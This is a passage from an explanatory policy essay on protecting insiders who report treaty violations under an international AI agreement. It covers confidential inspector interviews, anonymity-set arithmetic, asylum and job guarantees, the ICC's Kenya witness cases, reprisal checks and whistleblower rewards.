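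The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but the draft's commentary on asylum warns that an amendment or extra agreement may be needed before AI whistleblowing qualifies someone for protection. The convention also defines a refugee as someone already outside their country, so it does not cover a scientist who has not yet left. A better precedent cited in the commentary is a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology, though it selected them for their expertise rather than for giving testimony.

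### A visit to the inspectors' building

Baker and colleagues concentrate on confidentiality. Their procedure, introduced briefly in the first section, would work roughly like this:

1. The inspectors secure a building near the developer's offices. Employees can speak there without relying on a phone or computer that their government may have compromised.
2. The developer identifies the relevant staff. Inspectors check the list against publications and social media, and against the number of people such work normally requires. They can also test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require.
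3. The developer regularly sends various relevant employees to the building. Every visit lasts equally long.
4. Both sides agree on the subjects in advance. An employee may describe a violation in general terms and suggest where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.
5. The developer loads its declarations onto a computer, including training code and the computing power assigned to each project. The employee checks the parts about her own work. A representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
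6. The inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the declarations, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. They compare it with the hash of what the developer has declared elsewhere.

With the hidden screen, the developer knows that the inspectors have not read its secrets, and the inspectors know that the employee has looked at the declarations and that her employer could not see which lines she stopped at. The hash prevents the developer from showing her an honest declaration after giving the inspectors a false one.

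But the developer's representative can still watch her face and notice how long she reads, so she should say nothing about the declaration until she is alone with the inspectors. If the inspectors ask every visitor the same short list of questions in private, their choice of questions will not single anyone out.

Baker and colleagues also want the developer to be able to find out from its employees whether inspectors have pressed them for trade secrets. This protects the company, but it gives managers a reason to question employees after inspectors' visits, and a security officer could easily turn that conversation into an interrogation. An agreement could ban compulsory debriefings and let employees complain to a joint panel instead.

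The authors doubt that visits would defeat a determined government. It could divide the project so that each person knows only one part, choose people loyal enough to lie, or restrict the secret to a small group under surveillance. Inspectors also could not practically see everyone at large suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would mostly see those they thought relevant and could miss the person who knew.

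### Two hundred visitors, five suspects

Suppose 200 employees visit the building, roughly the number of authors listed on the paper for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. One of them tells the inspectors that a cluster of chips is missing from the declarations, and the inspectors ask to see it. Only five of the 200 knew about the cluster, so the government can immediately rule out the other 195, and the anonymity set is five.

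In the first section's model, an engineer speaks if the value she places on speaking, set at 10, exceeds her expected loss from a reprisal. With the same invented figures for the chance and severity of a reprisal, that loss is 80 times the probability that the authorities identify her. If they pick one suspect at random from those who knew, the results are as follows.

| Situation | People who could be the source | Probability of identification | Expected loss | Does she speak? |
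|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 visitors knew | 200 | 0.005 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Five visitors knew | 5 | 0.2 | 16 | No |
| Automation leaves two who knew | 2 | 0.5 | 40 | No |
| Five knew, but a second source is equally likely | 5 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
| Inspectors wait until 20 people know | 20 | 0.05 | 4 | Yes |

She needs at least eight others who knew the same fact, and automating research would leave her with fewer. If AI systems replace three of the five people who knew, only two suspects remain, even if the developer hires other staff and still sends 200 visitors. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power, not human experts. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers of AI systems, and builders and maintainers of data centres. Inspectors should therefore also interview electricians, purchasing staff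 and security guards, who can notice an undeclared building full of chips even though they may know nothing about a training method.

Inspectors can better protect a source by waiting before they ask about the cluster. Suppose the 200 employees visit in weekly groups. If the inspectors ask when only one of the five employees who know about the cluster has visited, the government has one suspect. If they wait until all five have visited, it has five. Waiting longer can add suspects if more employees learn of the cluster, but the hidden project continues in the meantime and its managers may move the chips.

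A second source works better when there is no time to wait. Electricity records, chip shipments or satellite images might have led the inspectors to the same place. If the government thinks this evidence is as likely to have prompted the request as a tip from an insider, the probability that it identifies the engineer halves from 0.2 to 0.1. The second source has to be genuine, because inspectors caught inventing one would lose the trust their other findings depend on. Even a genuine one is not always enough. If only two people knew, her expected loss would still be 20, twice the value she places on speaking.

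Better lie detectors could undermine these protections. Scher lists research on them as a possible measure, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable screening tools. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because it could be abused. If lie detectors worked reliably, a government could use them to ask each of the five whether they had talked. An agreement would have to forbid that question even if inspectors never used a lie detector.

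### Which protection answers which threat

Even perfect confidentiality does not pay a dismissed researcher's salary or get her across a border. The protections discussed so far address different dangers:

| Protection | Home government | Employer | Danger to relatives | Foreign attack on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Helps if enough people knew the secret | Helps on the same condition | Helps on the same condition | Helps only if interview lists stay secret too |
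| Exit permission | Lets her leave, if it comes in time | No help | Helps relatives it includes | Lets her move away |
| Visa | Lets her enter another country, perhaps only briefly | Helps a foreign worker if not tied to her job | Helps relatives it includes | May give her somewhere safer to live |
| Asylum | Prevents her forced return | No help with pay or work | Helps relatives the host accepts | Little help without police protection |
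| Job guarantee | No help | Replaces lost pay or work | Supports the household financially | No help |

An American citizen who fears her employer mainly needs a job guarantee and a quick way to enforce it. Her colleague on an H-1B visa also needs a residence permit that stays valid if she is fired. Asylum would be a poor substitute if the colleague fears only the company, because her home country may be safe.

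A Chinese researcher who fears prosecution needs exit permission for her household before she speaks, on the terms discussed in the section on China. She then needs a job in a country that will admit them and refuse to send them back. Safe-conduct papers from the host country help with airlines and border officials along the way, but they do not oblige Chinese officers to let her board.

For a researcher who plans to stay in her country, her government's written permission to speak matters more than a visa. Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare banned AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and encourage people to report it. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A researcher later accused of disloyalty could point to such an order, which,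 like the public order suggested for Iran, would not name any individuals.

None of these measures reliably stops a foreign state that wants to kill experts. The agreement could forbid such attacks and require interview lists to be kept secret, but a researcher at risk would still need the country she lived in to protect her physically.

### How the International Criminal Court relocates witnesses

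An AI inspectorate that promised to relocate staff would need states to carry out the promise. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave international crimes, also relies on states to relocate witnesses and has no police force. Its rules allow its registrar to negotiate relocation agreements with states and keep them confidential. The court can assess the danger to a witness and help with the move, but the host state has to issue the residence permit, and its police have to respond if someone tracks the witness down.

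The court's Kenya cases show how difficult this becomes when the accused hold power. The court charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, and both denied the charges. In March 2013, before either trial began, Kenyans elected them president and deputy president. Witnesses then had to testify against the leaders of a country where many of their relatives still lived.

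When the first witness testified against Ruto in September 2013, the court hid her face and distorted her voice. People on Kenyan social media soon circulated what they said was her name. Disguising a witness does little to protect her if her story identifies her. Similarly, deleting names from a report would protect few of the five engineers.

The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014. In April 2016 the judges ended the case against Ruto and his co-accused, the broadcaster Joshua Sang, without acquitting them. The prosecutor said that 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify in that case had withdrawn. Fear may not explain all of the withdrawals, because the court charged a Kenyan lawyer, Paul Gicheru, with bribing witnesses. He died in 2022 before the judges gave a verdict.

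Meshack Yebei, whom Ruto's lawyers described as an important defence witness, disappeared in Kenya in December 2014 and was later found dead. The court said it had offered him a safe home elsewhere, but that he had apparently gone back to his home area. Like Hussein Kamel and Shahram Amiri, he was in danger after returning. Although his death does not establish who killed him or why, it shows that giving a witness somewhere safe to live is not enough if he cannot bear to stay there or has strong reasons to go home.

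An inspectorate would find it easier than the court to keep its sources anonymous. A defendant normally has a right to know who is accusing him, but inspectors can use a tip to find physical evidence without ever identifying its source. The inspectorate's host states might face more pressure, however, because the governments most likely to object would include the United States and China.

The inspectorate would also need some host countries that both the American and Chinese governments could tolerate. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that, according to VOA, counts knowledge as part of sensitive technology. Beijing would probably see a Chinese researcher's move to any of these countries as a transfer of that knowledge to the American side. Washington would object just as strongly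 if an American researcher moved to a close partner of China.

The host countries should sign these agreements before the first interview, when nobody knows whose researchers will need help. Each agreement would have to set a deadline for issuing residence permits, give adults the right to work, name a police contact and refuse extradition on charges connected with the interview. The numbers could be small. If inspectors interview 1,000 people a year and 2 per cent need to move, each in a household of three, the host countries together would take 60 people a year. Including both spouses' parents could raise the total to 140.

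### Checking on people after the interview

Most interviewees would stay in their home country, so inspectors need to find out what happens to them. They could meet each person again after three months, a year and two years, in the same secured building, and ask about work, travel and family. They should check on everyone they interviewed, because meeting only those who had given useful information would identify them as sources.

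Such checks would be fairly good at revealing that someone had been imprisoned or had disappeared, because she would miss the appointment. The draft agreement gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself. The same deadlines could apply when an interviewee goes missing, and the government could be required to let inspectors meet her in private. A phone call or a letter would not be enough, since someone in custody might say whatever her guards wanted.

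Dismissals are much harder to interpret. If 5 per cent of staff leave a company in an ordinary year, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five people who knew about the cluster will leave within a year, even without any reprisal:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

To detect whether a company was punishing cooperation, inspectors would have to compare many interviewees with similar employees they had not interviewed. A pattern across hundreds of people could reveal the punishment, but too late for most of those affected. The job guarantee suggested earlier would help an individual sooner, because it pays out whatever reason the employer gives.

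Treating a reprisal as a violation of the agreement exposes the government to penalties. The draft's executive council could order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The threat of such heavy penalties may not be credible for one dismissal. A graduated scale would be more credible, starting with reinstatement and compensation and reserving sanctions for imprisonment or death. If the council decides these cases by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, so an independent panel should decide whether a reprisal occurred.

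If inspectors object only when a government arrests someone who helped them, their objection confirms to the government that the person helped. An agreement that protects every interviewee lets inspectors object to any suspicious arrest without revealing what the person said.

### Defection, false claims and cheating

A government asked to accept these protections would worry that asylum encourages its best researchers to defect and gives a rival the first chance to recruit them. The draft's commentary recognises part of this problem, noting that financial rewards might look like paying people to defect. The third-country plan from the section on China, with paid leave from AI work, would remove much of the rival's gain. Hosts could also grant asylum only after an independent panel finds that a researcher is in real danger, although a panel that demanded proof of a threat might act too late.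 Some poaching would remain, and a government would have to weigh it against what it could learn from the other side's researchers under the same rules.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps to collect. Wasil and colleagues report that three people received a total of $83 million for information that led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016. Breaking an AI agreement might not lead to a fine, so an inspectorate that wanted to reward whistleblowers would probably have to pay them a fixed amount.

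Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms an allegation. This removes most of the incentive to lie, but if the reward is $5 million and a guess has a 1 per cent chance of proving correct, sending the guess is still worth $50,000 on average. Inspectors could exclude vague tips and penalise deliberate invention, while protecting people who were honestly mistaken. Asylum and job guarantees should not depend on confirmation, for the reason given in discussing the Iraqi visas. Any reward should also arrive late and in an account abroad, because sudden wealth can identify a source.

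The hardest objection to answer is that a government willing to break the agreement will also break its promises to witnesses. It would already be risking sanctions for the secret project, and military action as a last resort under the draft, so an additional penalty for imprisoning an engineer who exposed the project would barely deter it. She would have to rely on protections that the government could not withdraw after she spoke, such as a household already abroad, money held by another country and inspectors who kept her name secret. If visits had been routine and the government stopped sending staff or blocked a welfare check, inspectors would at least learn that something had changed.

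Protection can still make cheating riskier if only a minority of insiders trust it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international programme would discourage states from breaking an agreement by making discovery more likely. Suppose that 20 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 18 per cent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 5 per cent, the total rises to 64 per cent:

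1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With only five people in the secret, the same protection gives a 23 per cent chance that at least one will talk. They are also unlikely to decide independently, because a cheating government would select them for loyalty and watch them all. Such selection and surveillance might bring each person's chance of talking close to zero, and inspectors would then have to find the project through its chips and electricity use.
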